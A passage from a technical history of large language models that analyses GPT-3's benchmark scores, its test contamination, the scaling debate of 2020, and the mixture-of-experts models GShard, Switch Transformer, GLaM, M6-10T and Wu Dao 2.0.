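Scores on TriviaQA rose most evenly. The model has to answer from what it learned in training, without consulting documents, so the result fits the idea that larger models hold more facts. GPT-3 scored 71.2%, compared with 50.1% for an 11-billion-parameter T5 that Google researchers had fine-tuned on such questions and 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents while it answered.

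The same comparison went the other way on Natural Questions, a test that depends heavily on fine details from Wikipedia. GPT-3 scored 29.9%, while a fine-tuned T5 with a sixteenth of the parameters scored 36.6%. The T5 had also received extra pretraining for question answering, so size was clearly not the only way to improve at factual questions.

On LAMBADA, a language model has no indication that the missing word ends the passage, so it may predict a word that continues the sentence. GPT-2's developers had filtered out common words for this reason. Brown and colleagues wrote the few-shot examples as sentences with one blank to fill, which showed that the answer was a single word. These examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points over the zero-shot result, but they lowered the 125-million-parameter model's accuracy by about 20 points, from 42.7% to 22.0%.

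On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples in each prompt, or 256 across the tasks. The larger version of BERT averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. GPT-3's average rose steadily with model size and with the number of examples. Its scores varied widely by task, from 92.0% on COPA, within 3 points of the best system, to 49.4% on another task where guessing gives 50%.

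Translation also improved smoothly, and was much better into English than out of it. On a 100-point scale measuring overlap with a human translation, GPT-3 scored 39.5 for Romanian to English, near the best specialised system, but 21.0 for English to Romanian. Brown and colleagues suspected that the tokeniser caused the gap, because OpenAI had built it for GPT-2 from almost entirely English text. Such a tokeniser would split Romanian into awkward fragments, making it harder for the model to write than to read.

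The last column gives the results of a writing test. OpenAI took the titles and subtitles of 25 news articles and had at least four of the models write articles to go with them, with three real articles in the prompt as examples. For each model, about 80 people in the United States then judged whether a person or a machine had written each piece. They were right 86% of the time with a deliberately bad control model, but only 52% of the time with GPT-3, barely better than guessing. The result was the same for articles of about 500 words. The readers were ordinary internet users reading short pieces, and Brown and colleagues noted that detection software might do better. Readers correctly classified GPT-3's most convincing article 12% of the time and its least convincing one 61% of the time.

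### Arithmetic and other scores that rose late

Some scores stayed low for the seven smaller models and were much higher for the largest. Arithmetic is the clearest case. OpenAI wrote 2,000 random problems of each kind in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Problem | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
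| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Three one-digit numbers, such as 6+(4×8) | 21.3% |

The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and every other type of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The full GPT-3 did much better with no examples in the prompt than any smaller model did with examples.

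Analogy questions from the old SAT college entrance exam show a milder version of the pattern. GPT-3 answered 65.2% of the 374 questions correctly in the few-shot setting, while college applicants averaged 57%. It scored more than 10 points higher than the 13-billion-parameter model. Only the largest model gained significantly from examples in the prompt.

These jumps are partly a product of which sizes OpenAI trained. Each model has two or three times as many parameters as the next smallest, except the largest, which has 13 times as many. An ability that improved gradually between 13 and 175 billion parameters would look sudden in these data. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) later counted GPT-3's arithmetic among the abilities that emerge with scale, but cautioned that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual improvement.

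### Comparing two pieces of text

GPT-3 did worst on tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. In WiC, the SuperGLUE task on which it scored 49.4%, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question, but none worked well.

In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test uses examples selected because they had fooled earlier models. The seven smaller models scored about 33%, the same as guessing, with or without examples in the prompt. In the hardest of the three rounds, the largest model closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best fine-tuned system. The smaller models also did poorly on RTE, a simpler test of the same kind, while the largest scored 69.0%.

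GPT-3's reading comprehension results were uneven. It scored 85.0 on CoQA, a conversational test, up from GPT-2's 55 and within a few points of human performance. On RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese secondary schools, it got 46.8% on the high-school questions, while the best fine-tuned system got 90.0%. On DROP, which requires some counting and arithmetic over a passage, it scored 36.5, compared with 89.1 for the best fine-tuned system.

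Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might be the cause. Unlike BERT, GPT-3 reads only from left to right, so it can't take the second sentence into account while processing the first. They proposed building a model of GPT-3's size that reads in both directions. WiC turned out not to require this. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, scored above chance on it once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters.

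The paper also lists failures that none of its benchmarks captured. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Its longer texts were repetitive, drifted off topic and sometimes contradicted earlier passages.

### Test questions in the training text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a large part of the public web, where test questions often appear. If the training text included those questions and their answers, a high score might reflect only memorization. OpenAI tried to prevent this by searching the training text for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test, and removing each match along with 200 characters on either side. A bug made the filter miss long documents such as books. Brown and colleagues discovered it after training had finished, when retraining would have cost too much.

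"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured how much overlap between the tests and the training text affected GPT-3's scores. For each test, it flagged every question that shared a run of usually 8 to 13 words with the training text, then scored GPT-3 again on the remaining questions. If the model had memorised answers, it should do worse on the unflagged questions. For a quarter of the tests, more than half the questions were flagged, yet in most cases the score barely changed. On LAMBADA, where much of the overlap was genuine, the score changed by less than half a point.

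The exceptions needed a closer look:

- **Winograd**, the older pronoun test, had 132 of its 273 questions in the training text in some form. The score on the unflagged questions was 2.6% lower.
- **PIQA**, a test of everyday physical knowledge, scored 3 points lower on the unflagged questions. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop. It had much less room to memorise, so the flagged questions may simply have been easier.
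- **DROP** fell from 36.5 to 29.5, but only 6% of its questions were unflagged. The training text contained the passages and none of the questions, and the test supplies the passage anyway.
- Four language-modelling tests based on Wikipedia and a test based on children's books were almost entirely in the training text, so OpenAI dropped them.

This is decent evidence that copying does not explain most of the scores, and few developers at the time checked so thoroughly. But a search for identical runs of words misses questions that a web page has reworded. The unflagged questions could also be easier than the flagged ones, which would hide an effect of memorisation. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this second problem, but argued that it was unlikely to produce so many differences close to zero.

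### Memorised sums

The same worry applies more strongly to arithmetic, since the web is full of sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17 of them, and only 2 of the subtraction problems. When GPT-3 got a sum wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating badly rather than looking up answers.

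For three-digit sums, this is fairly convincing evidence against memorization. There are a million possible additions of two numbers below 1,000, and the search found under 1% of the sampled problems in the training data. The 100% score on two-digit addition could be partly recall, because there are only 10,000 such additions, few enough that most could have appeared in the training data, and the reported search covered only three-digit problems. The fall in accuracy from 80% at three digits to 10% at five also suggests that GPT-3 had not learned a general method, since a procedure for carrying works at any length.

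### How much depended on the prompt

GPT-3's scores could depend heavily on the number of examples in the prompt. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, it got 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with 64, although the facts in the model were the same each time. Brown and colleagues thought that the style of the questions or of the expected answers was unfamiliar to the model, and that the examples conveyed it. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored lower with one example than with none (72.5% against 76.2%), perhaps because one is too few to reveal the pattern.

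Some of GPT-3's published scores depended on more labelled data than the handful of examples in each prompt. Where a test came with a separate development set, a batch of labelled questions set aside for tuning, OpenAI used it to choose how many examples to put in the prompt. On three tests, it also used a different scoring method because that method worked better on the development set. A user with a new task and ten examples would probably do somewhat worse than the published scores.

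The strongest evidence that examples teach the model something comes from word puzzles. In one, the model had to restore a word after some letters were moved from one end to the other, so that "lyinevitab" becomes "inevitably". GPT-3 solved 3.7% of these with instructions alone, 21.7% with one example and 37.9% with a hundred. In another, the model had to remove stray punctuation from between the letters of a word, and a hundred examples raised its score from 8.3% to 67.2%. No version could spell a word backwards. These puzzles are hard for a language model because it receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

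Brown and colleagues took the gap between the model's results with instructions alone and with examples as a sign that it learns the puzzles from the prompt. They reasoned that such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web, though they couldn't confirm this. The model must have learned translation in training, however, because 64 sentences are too few to learn French from.

### The argument over scaling in 2020

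Jared Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, was among the clearest advocates of building larger models. He argued from the scaling laws that loss should keep falling, since it had fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off. He and his co-authors accepted that the returns diminish, but argued that small, smooth improvements in loss might conceal large changes in ability, much as one cannot tell from steady growth in the whole economy which technologies are behind it.

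Yonatan Bisk, a language researcher, and his co-authors drew the opposite conclusion in 2020, before GPT-3 appeared. They pointed out that Turing-NLG was twice the size of Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5 points higher on LAMBADA. They wrote that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". They also argued that a model that learns only from text has no experience of the physical world, and so lacks much of the context that people bring to language.

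In reply to the LAMBADA point, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 8 points above Turing-NLG, and 86.4% few-shot, 18 points above it. They therefore thought scaling was still promising.

That reply is weaker than it looks. The GPT-3 models allow a fairer test, since they differ in little besides size. From 13 to 175 billion parameters, zero-shot accuracy rose from 72.5% to 76.2%, about one point per doubling, which is even less than the gain Bisk had found disappointing. More than half of the 18-point gain came from something other than size, because the 2.7-billion-parameter model, a sixth the size of Turing-NLG, already beat Turing-NLG by 10 points with the same kind of prompt as the largest GPT-3 model.

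Bisk and his co-authors were right that each doubling of model size improved LAMBADA results only slightly. Their conclusion doesn't follow, though, because LAMBADA measures one skill. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80%, and general-knowledge accuracy rose by 14 points. Those gains are much closer to what Kaplan had argued for. But the scaling laws predicted only the loss, which could not show in advance that arithmetic would improve while WiC stayed at chance.

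The disagreement about experience of the world was narrower than the one about size. Brown and colleagues cited Bisk's paper on this point and largely accepted it. They expected that training a model only to predict text would eventually hit limits, whatever its size, partly because the training objective treats every token as equally important. They suggested learning from human judgements of what a good answer is, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding images. They did not say how much larger a text-only model could usefully become, and they said GPT-3 might already be running into the limit.

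## Switch Transformer and the first trillion-parameter models

A month after OpenAI published GPT-3, *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) described a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3, that trained in four days. Seven months later, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) described a general language model with 1.6 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use only about 1.5 billion parameters for each token, so their total parameter counts are a poor measure of training compute, and the totals also turned out to be a poor guide to what the models could do.

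### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

The gating network that chooses among a layer's experts, also called the router, is just a small table of parameters. Each token goes through five steps:

1. The layer multiplies the token's list of numbers by the router's table, which has one column per expert. This gives every expert a score.
2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
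3. It sends the token to the expert with the highest probability, or to the top two.
4. Each chosen expert processes the token just as an ordinary feed-forward part would.
5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by that expert's probability and adds up the results.

The multiplication in step 5 makes the router trainable. The choice in step 3 is all-or-nothing, so a tiny change to the router's table usually doesn't affect it and provides no information about which way to adjust the table. The probability changes smoothly and scales the expert's output, so training can raise it wherever that output helped.

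Without constraints, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Lepikhin and colleagues warn that the remaining experts then get little training, while the busy ones slow the whole run. One of the two ways developers counter this is to cap the number of tokens each expert accepts. With 1,000 tokens, 10 experts and 25% slack, each expert takes at most 125. Any further token skips the layer and moves on unchanged, which typically happened to less than 1% of tokens in the Switch models.

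The other is a penalty for imbalance. For each expert, Fedus and colleagues multiply the share of tokens it received by the average probability the router gave it. They then sum these products and multiply by the number of experts. With four experts, the result is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1 if they share the tokens evenly, and 4 if one expert gets every token with certainty. Training adds 1% of this number to the loss, enough to push the router towards using the experts evenly without distorting predictions much.

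### Eight times the parameters for the same arithmetic

A dense transformer with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 has 302 million parameters by the formula given earlier. A sparse version replaces the feed-forward part of every other layer with 22 experts of the same size and sends each token to one of them.

| Part of the model | Dense | Sparse, total | Sparse, used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 101 million | 101 million | 101 million |
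| Ordinary feed-forward parts | 201 million | 101 million | 101 million |
| Experts | none | 2,215 million | 101 million |
| Routers | none | 0.3 million | 0.3 million |
| Whole model | 302 million | 2,416 million | 302 million |

The total parameter count grows eightfold, while the arithmetic per token grows by about 0.1%, all of it from the routers. Estimated training compute also hardly changes, because the usual estimate for sparse models counts only active parameters, as *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes. Memory does grow eightfold.

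When Du and colleagues raised the number of experts in a small GLaM from 32 to 256, its total parameters grew from 20 billion to 105 billion, while the parameters active for each token rose only from 1.878 billion to 1.886 billion. Scores generally improved. Adding experts also increases communication, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to be sent to the right one. In GShard, going from 128 experts to 2,048 made each device's work take 1.7 times as long.

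### GShard: 600 billion parameters for translation

Lepikhin and colleagues trained a single model, GShard, to translate 100 languages into English. They used about 13 billion sentence pairs mined from the web and compared the results on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. A TPU core-year is one core of Google's TPU chip running for a year.

| Model | Parameters | Average BLEU | TPU core-years |
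|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate dense models, one per language | 0.4 billion each | 30.8 | 29 |
| One dense model, 96 layers | 2.3 billion | 36.9 | about 235 |
| Sparse, 12 layers, 128 experts | 12.5 billion | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| Sparse, 36 layers, 512 experts | 150 billion | 43.7 | 15.5 |
| Sparse, 36 layers, 2,048 experts | 600 billion | 44.3 | 22.4 |

The largest sparse model beat the dense one by 7 points with a tenth of the chip time. Sparsity explains only part of that saving. Du and colleagues count 1.5 billion parameters used per token in the 600-billion-parameter model, so the dense model needed only about one and a half times as much arithmetic per token. Most of the saving probably came from using the chips more efficiently, since the dense model used an older method of spreading its layers over them.

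The last two rows matter more for this history. Quadrupling the parameters from 150 to 600 billion added 0.6 points, while tripling the number of layers added 2 to 4 points in every case tested. Extra experts mostly helped languages with plenty of training text, which had been sharing the model's limited capacity with the other languages. Languages with little text gained more from parameters that all languages share, and on those the dense model clearly beat the sparse model with 12.5 billion parameters. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes a formula for this trade-off that predicts each language's loss from the number of experts and the number of languages.

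Lepikhin and colleagues also built a 60-layer version with a trillion parameters. They managed to train it with careful manual intervention, but it was numerically unstable, and they left its results out of the paper.

### What Switch Transformer simplified

Shazeer and others had conjectured in 2017 that a router needs to send each token to at least two experts, because otherwise it has nothing to compare. Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough. On the same 32 TPU cores, their best one-expert model took 62.8 hours to reach a given loss, compared with 68.7 for the best two-expert model and 131.1 for the dense T5-Large. Using one expert instead of two therefore saved less than a tenth of the time. It helped most when the cap on tokens per expert was tight, as it usually is in very large models that are short of memory.

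Stable training mattered at least as much. GShard had used 32-bit numbers throughout. A Switch model's training collapsed in the faster 16-bit format, but using 32 bits only inside the router fixed this and ran 20% faster than using them everywhere. Smaller initial parameter values also made early training far less erratic.

The speed-ups over T5, Google's earlier dense model, depend on which T5 one picks:

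- A Switch model with 64 experts matched the small T5-Base in a seventh of the time, at the same arithmetic per token.
- A Switch model of the same class matched T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token, 2.5 times as fast.
- The 1.6-trillion model reached a given loss four times as fast as the 11-billion T5-XXL on the same computing budget.

All of these measure how fast the training loss falls. They don't show that the finished model is better at anything.

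### 1.6 trillion parameters against 395 billion

Fedus and colleagues built two very large models with opposite designs. Switch-C has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 2,048 small experts in each expert layer. Switch-XXL has 64 large experts in each expert layer and requires as many floating-point operations as T5-XXL.

| Model | Total parameters | FLOP per sequence | Loss after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
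| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion | 1.043 |

Switch-XXL, the smaller sparse model, has a lower loss than Switch-C, which has four times the parameters but does a seventh of the arithmetic per token. Switch-XXL also did better on SQuAD, the one task for which the paper compares the two directly. SQuAD tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and Switch-XXL got 89.6% exactly right to Switch-C's 87.7%. Fedus and colleagues call this a striking anomaly, given how close the losses are, and suspect that the amount of arithmetic per token matters in some way they don't yet understand.

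The rest of the task results come from a Switch-XXL trained on about half as much text as T5-XXL, because its training was sometimes unstable and the researchers did not run it to the end. After fine-tuning, it beat T5-XXL on factual questions answered without reference text, scoring 47.5% against 42.9% on TriviaQA. It scored 87.5 on the SuperGLUE language tasks, below T5's 89.3, but raised the record on ANLI, the adversarial test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 49.4% to 65.7%. Du and colleagues later attributed the 47.5% to Switch-C, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, but it appears to belong to Switch-XXL, which leaves Switch-C with almost no published task results.

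### GLaM against GPT-3

Google's GLaM, from December 2021, was the first of these models to be evaluated like GPT-3, by prompting without fine-tuning. It has 1.2 trillion parameters and uses 96.6 billion of them per token, far more than GShard or Switch-C uses, because its experts are much larger. Averaged over 29 tests, GLaM scored 62.7 zero-shot, against GPT-3's 56.9, and 68.1 few-shot, against 65.2. Based on the few-shot scores in the paper's appendix, GLaM beat GPT-3 on 21 tests, lost on 7 and tied on one.

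The average somewhat overstates GLaM's advantage over GPT-3. Du and colleagues left out the arithmetic, word-puzzle and translation tests that OpenAI had used. The average also includes DROP, a test of counting and sums over a passage, on which GLaM scored 58.6 and GPT-3 scored 36.5. Without DROP, GLaM's few-shot lead on tasks where the model writes its own answer shrinks from about 3 points to half a point.

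A better comparison is with a dense model of 137 billion parameters, which Du and colleagues trained on the same text as GLaM. In few-shot tests, GLaM scored about 4.5 points higher on both written-answer and multiple-choice tasks, while using 30% fewer parameters per token. Better training data can't explain the gap, so it is good evidence that sparsity helped.

Training GLaM on 600 billion tokens took 456 megawatt-hours, about a third of the 1,287 that GPT-3 took. The saving must come from Google's newer chips and software, because by the compute rule GLaM's training comes to 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³. Sparsity did save arithmetic in a shorter run of 280 billion tokens, after which GLaM already matched or slightly exceeded GPT-3's performance. That run took 213 megawatt-hours, a sixth of GPT-3's energy. It needed about half of GPT-3's arithmetic, and the newer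 chips and software account for the remaining factor of three.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that GLaM's size is a drawback. At two bytes per parameter the model fills 2.4 terabytes, so a company has to keep enough chips running to hold all of it even when it serves few users.

### M6-10T: ten trillion parameters and one loss curve

In October 2021, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) at Alibaba reported a model with 10 trillion parameters in *M6-10T*, nearly six times as many as China's Wu Dao 2.0 from the same year. They trained it on 512 GPUs in about 10 days.

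The parameters alone take up 20 terabytes at two bytes each, more than 512 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each can hold. The researchers kept part of the model in the servers' main memory, and copying data back and forth made each training step last about 180 seconds. To speed up training, they first had all 48 layers share one set of about 210 billion parameters, which cut each step to 14 seconds. They then copied that set into every layer and let the copies diverge as training continued. This allowed them to run 15,000 steps in the 10 days, compared with 1,300 steps in three days for a conventional run.

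By those timings, the model was still sharing its parameters for roughly 11,000 of the 15,000 steps. The first stage used only 256 of the GPUs, and at eight samples per GPU per step, the whole run covered around 40 million samples. If these were as long as the samples in the researchers' smaller experiments, the model trained on about 20 billion tokens, a fifteenth as many as GPT-3.

The only result for the full-size model is its loss curve on Alibaba's own data, which is lower than that of the company's earlier one-trillion-parameter model for the same number of samples. Lin and colleagues say it remains open whether this would help on real tasks. Their task tests used a 1.4-billion-parameter version. Even with longer training, its perplexity on WikiText-103 was only slightly better than that of a model a quarter of its size (16.52 against 16.59), and it summarised news slightly worse. M6-10T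 demonstrated that 512 GPUs can store and update 10 trillion parameters, but gave no evidence that the model could do anything a smaller one couldn't.

### How many dense parameters a sparse one is worth

In the Switch results, from T5-Large to T5-XXL, the loss falls as the parameter count to the power −0.078. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) fitted the same exponent to DeepMind's dense models in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. This trend gives a rough estimate of the size of the dense model that would match each Switch model's loss.

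| Sparse model | Total parameters | Dense model with equal loss | Sparse parameters per dense one | Dense model with equal arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-Base | 7 billion | 1.1 billion | 6 | 0.2 billion |
| Switch-Large | 26 billion | 4.3 billion | 6 | 0.7 billion |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 32 billion | 12 | 11 billion |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 21 billion | 76 | 1.5 billion |

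The figures for the two largest models come from extending the line beyond the largest dense model in the data. They are probably a little low, because T5-XXL trained on easier text with duplicated passages, which made its loss look better. Even so, the trillion-parameter Switch-C seems to perform about as well as a dense model with 20 or 30 billion parameters. It uses as much computation per token as a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it needs a lot of memory.

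In GShard, 12.5 billion sparse parameters matched 2.3 billion dense ones, a similar rate at the low end of about 5 to 1. The full GLaM beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, so it needed fewer than 7 sparse parameters for each dense one. But a middle-sized GLaM with 143 billion parameters scored about the same few-shot as a dense model with 8.7 billion, a rate of 16 to 1. Factual recall is the one clear exception. On TriviaQA the 143-billion model scored 67.7%, much closer to the 70.0% of the dense 137-billion model than to the 56.4% of the 8.7-billion one. A sparse parameter may be worth half a dense one or more for storing facts, but between a fifth and a sixteenth for most other things, and less still in Switch-C, which has thousands of small experts.

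Clark and colleagues turned this exchange rate into a law. They trained 168 models of six sizes, with up to 512 experts per layer, and found that the loss follows

log(loss) ≈ a log N + b log E + c log N × log E + d

where N is the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. With one expert, the formula reduces to the ordinary law for dense models. Setting the two equal gives the dense size with the same loss, N′, which Clark and colleagues call the effective parameter count:

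log N′ = log N + ((b + c log N) / a) × log E

Both a and b are negative and c is positive, so the fraction shrinks as N grows, and each extra expert adds less to a large model than to a small one. The full law also limits the gain from adding experts. The law held even for a router that learns nothing and assigns each token to an expert by the token's number in the vocabulary, though learned routers did better.

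Taken literally, the formula implies a model size beyond which extra experts stop helping. That limit may be an artefact of the experiment, because Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Later work found that the benefit of experts grows as a model of fixed size trains on more text, and *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) draws on this work to add the number of training tokens to the formula. A large sparse model with a long training run could therefore perform better than the 2022 law predicts.

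Newer papers also differ on which parameter count to use. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), the active count alone predicted the loss poorly, with a fit of 0.641 where 1 would be perfect. Adding a measure of sparsity raised the fit to 0.944. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives a theoretical upper limit on the error that depends almost entirely on the active count, with the number of experts adding only a small term for routing. Both results can be right, since a real model's error can be any distance below the limit, but only the measured fits help to predict how much adding experts will improve a model.

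None of these fits covers models nearly as large as the largest of 2021. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) estimates that the best number of experts per token is about seven, compared with one in Switch and two in GLaM. However, it reports accurate predictions only for models of up to 9 billion total parameters, and Switch-C was about 175 times larger.

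## Wu Dao 2.0: China's 1.75 trillion parameters

On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, 150 billion more than Google's Switch-C and ten times as many as GPT-3. But Wu Dao 2.0, like Switch-C, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a tiny fraction of its parameters for each token. The design its makers described a year later implies that it probably used between 5 and 8 billion parameters per token, so GPT-3 did 20 to 36 times as much arithmetic for each one.

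### What BAAI announced

BAAI opened in 2018 with significant help from China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government, according to *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021), a PingWest report on the Wu Dao 2.0 launch. The institute's leaders often mentioned OpenAI. Its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, compared large models to power stations that would turn data into intelligence for other companies' products.

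The state press treated the parameter count as a national record. Hua (2021), in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, reported in Science and Technology Daily that the model had more parameters than Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion, and was China's first with over a trillion. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) presented the model as a sign of China's ambition to lead the world in AI.

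Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led the project. *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022) reproduces his later interview with the podcast Eye on AI, in which he said the project officially started around October 2020, eight months before the announcement, and had a team of more than 100 people. They wanted to build the largest pretrained model. For training, they had about 1.5 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text, 1.4 terabytes of English text and 2 terabytes of images, or 4.9 terabytes in all. They trained the largest models on a Chinese supercomputer called Sunway, and models of 10 or 100 billion parameters on ordinary hardware.

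BAAI had collected much more data than this. According to a report on the developer site SegmentFault, which survives in a rough machine translation, BAAI had 3 terabytes of Chinese text and 90 terabytes of images paired with text. If those figures are right, the training set was about a twentieth of what it had collected.

At the conference, the institute showed Wu Dao writing classical Chinese poems, captioning pictures and drawing pictures from descriptions. Analytics India Magazine's *Wu Dao 2.0* reported that the institute also claimed to have beaten the best published results on nine benchmarks. The article's headline called the model China's answer to GPT-3, "Only Better".

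### Many models under one name

Wu Dao refers to both a project and a model, which makes the benchmark claims hard to interpret. BAAI released Wu Dao 1.0 in March 2021 as a set of separate models. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* lists four branches: Wen Yuan for Chinese text, Wen Lan for matching pictures with text, Wen Su for predicting protein shapes, and Wen Hui for more general abilities. Wen Hui included the 1.75-trillion-parameter model and several much smaller models, which produced most of the benchmark results.

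| Model | Task | Parameters | What its makers claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan, March 2021 | Chinese text | 2.6 billion | level with GPT-3 on 20 Chinese tasks |
| GLM | understanding and writing text | 10 billion | better than Turing-NLG (17 billion) on several tasks |
| CogView | drawing pictures from text | 4 billion | better than OpenAI's DALL·E |
| Wu Dao 2.0, full model | text and images | 1.75 trillion | ten times the size of GPT-3 |

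GLM stands for General Language Model and is unrelated to Google's GLaM. The researchers hide a stretch of text, as BERT's developers did, and train the model to fill it in one token at a time, as GPT-3 writes. They combined the two methods because Tang wanted one model for both understanding text, where BERT is better, and producing it, where GPT-3 is better.

CogView treats drawing as a language task, turning a picture into a series of tokens, placing them after the tokens of the caption, and learning to predict them all in order. To draw, it produces a number of candidate pictures, estimates how well each would predict the caption, and keeps the best ones. The comparison with DALL·E is fair, since both teams measured their pictures against the same public set of captioned photographs, but CogView has 4 billion parameters, not 1.75 trillion. Du likewise credits the wins over OpenAI's CLIP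 and Google's ALIGN, which match images with captions, to "sub-models".

The Wen Yuan claim, which Synced (2021) reported in March, is weak evidence of how the model compares with GPT-3 in general. GPT-3 has 67 times as many parameters, but its training text was overwhelmingly English, so a small model trained on Chinese should do well against it in Chinese.

Tsinghua University makes a similar comparison for a later Wen Yuan model, which has 198 billion parameters and needed 320 GPUs, while GPT-3 has 175 billion and used 10,000. The Wen Yuan model is sparse, expanded from a dense model with 11 billion parameters, so it doesn't use most of its parameters for any one token. Part of the apparent saving in GPUs comes from counting these unused parameters as equivalent to GPT-3's.

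### FastMoE and the dependence on Google

In early 2021, Google had the only system that could train large mixture-of-experts models at scale. The system depended on Google's TPU chips and its Mesh TensorFlow programming framework, and the version behind Switch Transformer was not public. Most researchers outside Google used NVIDIA GPUs and a different framework, PyTorch. The existing PyTorch programs for mixture-of-experts models could use only one GPU.

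*FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) filled this gap in March with a free PyTorch system that could spread experts over many GPUs. A developer could convert an existing Megatron-LM model by adding two lines of code to replace its feed-forward parts with experts. Tang called FastMoE the cornerstone of the Wu Dao project.

FastMoE's first purpose was to make experts run fast on a single GPU. A GPU is efficient when it multiplies one table of parameters by hundreds or thousands of lists at once. In an expert layer, the router sends neighbouring tokens to different experts, so the simplest program handles tokens one at a time. Jiaao He, FastMoE's main developer, and colleagues found that this used less than 5% of the GPU's top speed. FastMoE sorts the tokens by expert, lets each expert process its tokens in one block, then puts the results back in their original order. Jiaao He reported a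 speedup of up to 47 times.

Spreading the experts over several GPUs adds another difficulty. No GPU knows how many tokens it will receive until the routers have made their choices, so it can't reserve memory in advance. FastMoE deals with this in stages:

1. Each GPU runs the router on its own tokens and counts how many are going to each expert.
2. The GPUs exchange these counts. Each one now knows how many tokens to expect and where they will come from, and reserves enough memory.
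3. The GPUs exchange the tokens themselves.
4. The experts process what they have received, and the results return to the GPUs that sent the tokens.

FastMoE also labels each parameter to record whether the GPUs must keep its copies identical. Every GPU has a copy of the router, so the GPUs average their gradients for it. Each expert exists on only one GPU, and its gradients stay there.

The published tests were small. In one, going from two GPUs to eight raised the speed from 10 to 25 trillion operations per second, a 2.5-fold gain from four times the hardware. The researchers attributed the shortfall to communication.

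In the other, they trained two versions of a 12-layer GPT model on eight GPUs for 70 hours. One was dense, and the other had 96 experts in each layer and sent each token to two of them. The experts were half the usual width, so both versions did the same amount of arithmetic per token. The dense model completed about three times as many steps because it didn't have to route tokens to experts, but the sparse one still reached a lower loss in the same time. This is decent evidence that experts helped on ordinary GPUs, but little evidence of how well 480 experts would work on a supercomputer.

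In March FastMoE also lacked a way to stop the router from overusing a few experts. Hua reported at the June launch that a new version supported the load-balancing methods of GShard and Switch Transformer. Six weeks later, Tang still listed load balancing as unfinished in an interview with Zeta Alpha (2021), but his answer repeats the March paper almost word for word, so it was probably out of date.

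On the podcast, Tang said that FastMoE was much faster than Google's system. The FastMoE paper had tested it only against a one-GPU PyTorch program by an independent developer. Seven months after the Wu Dao 2.0 launch, Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) reviewed the available systems and found that FastMoE still had no published results from large-scale training.

### A dense model of 4.8 billion parameters and 480 experts

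For over a year BAAI left the design of the full model vague. *GLM-130B* (2022), a post about a newer model from Tang's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) at Tsinghua, then reported that the team had started Wu Dao 2.0 from a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters and extended it with 480 experts to 1.75 trillion. The post gives no further detail, but this is enough to estimate how much of the model each token used.

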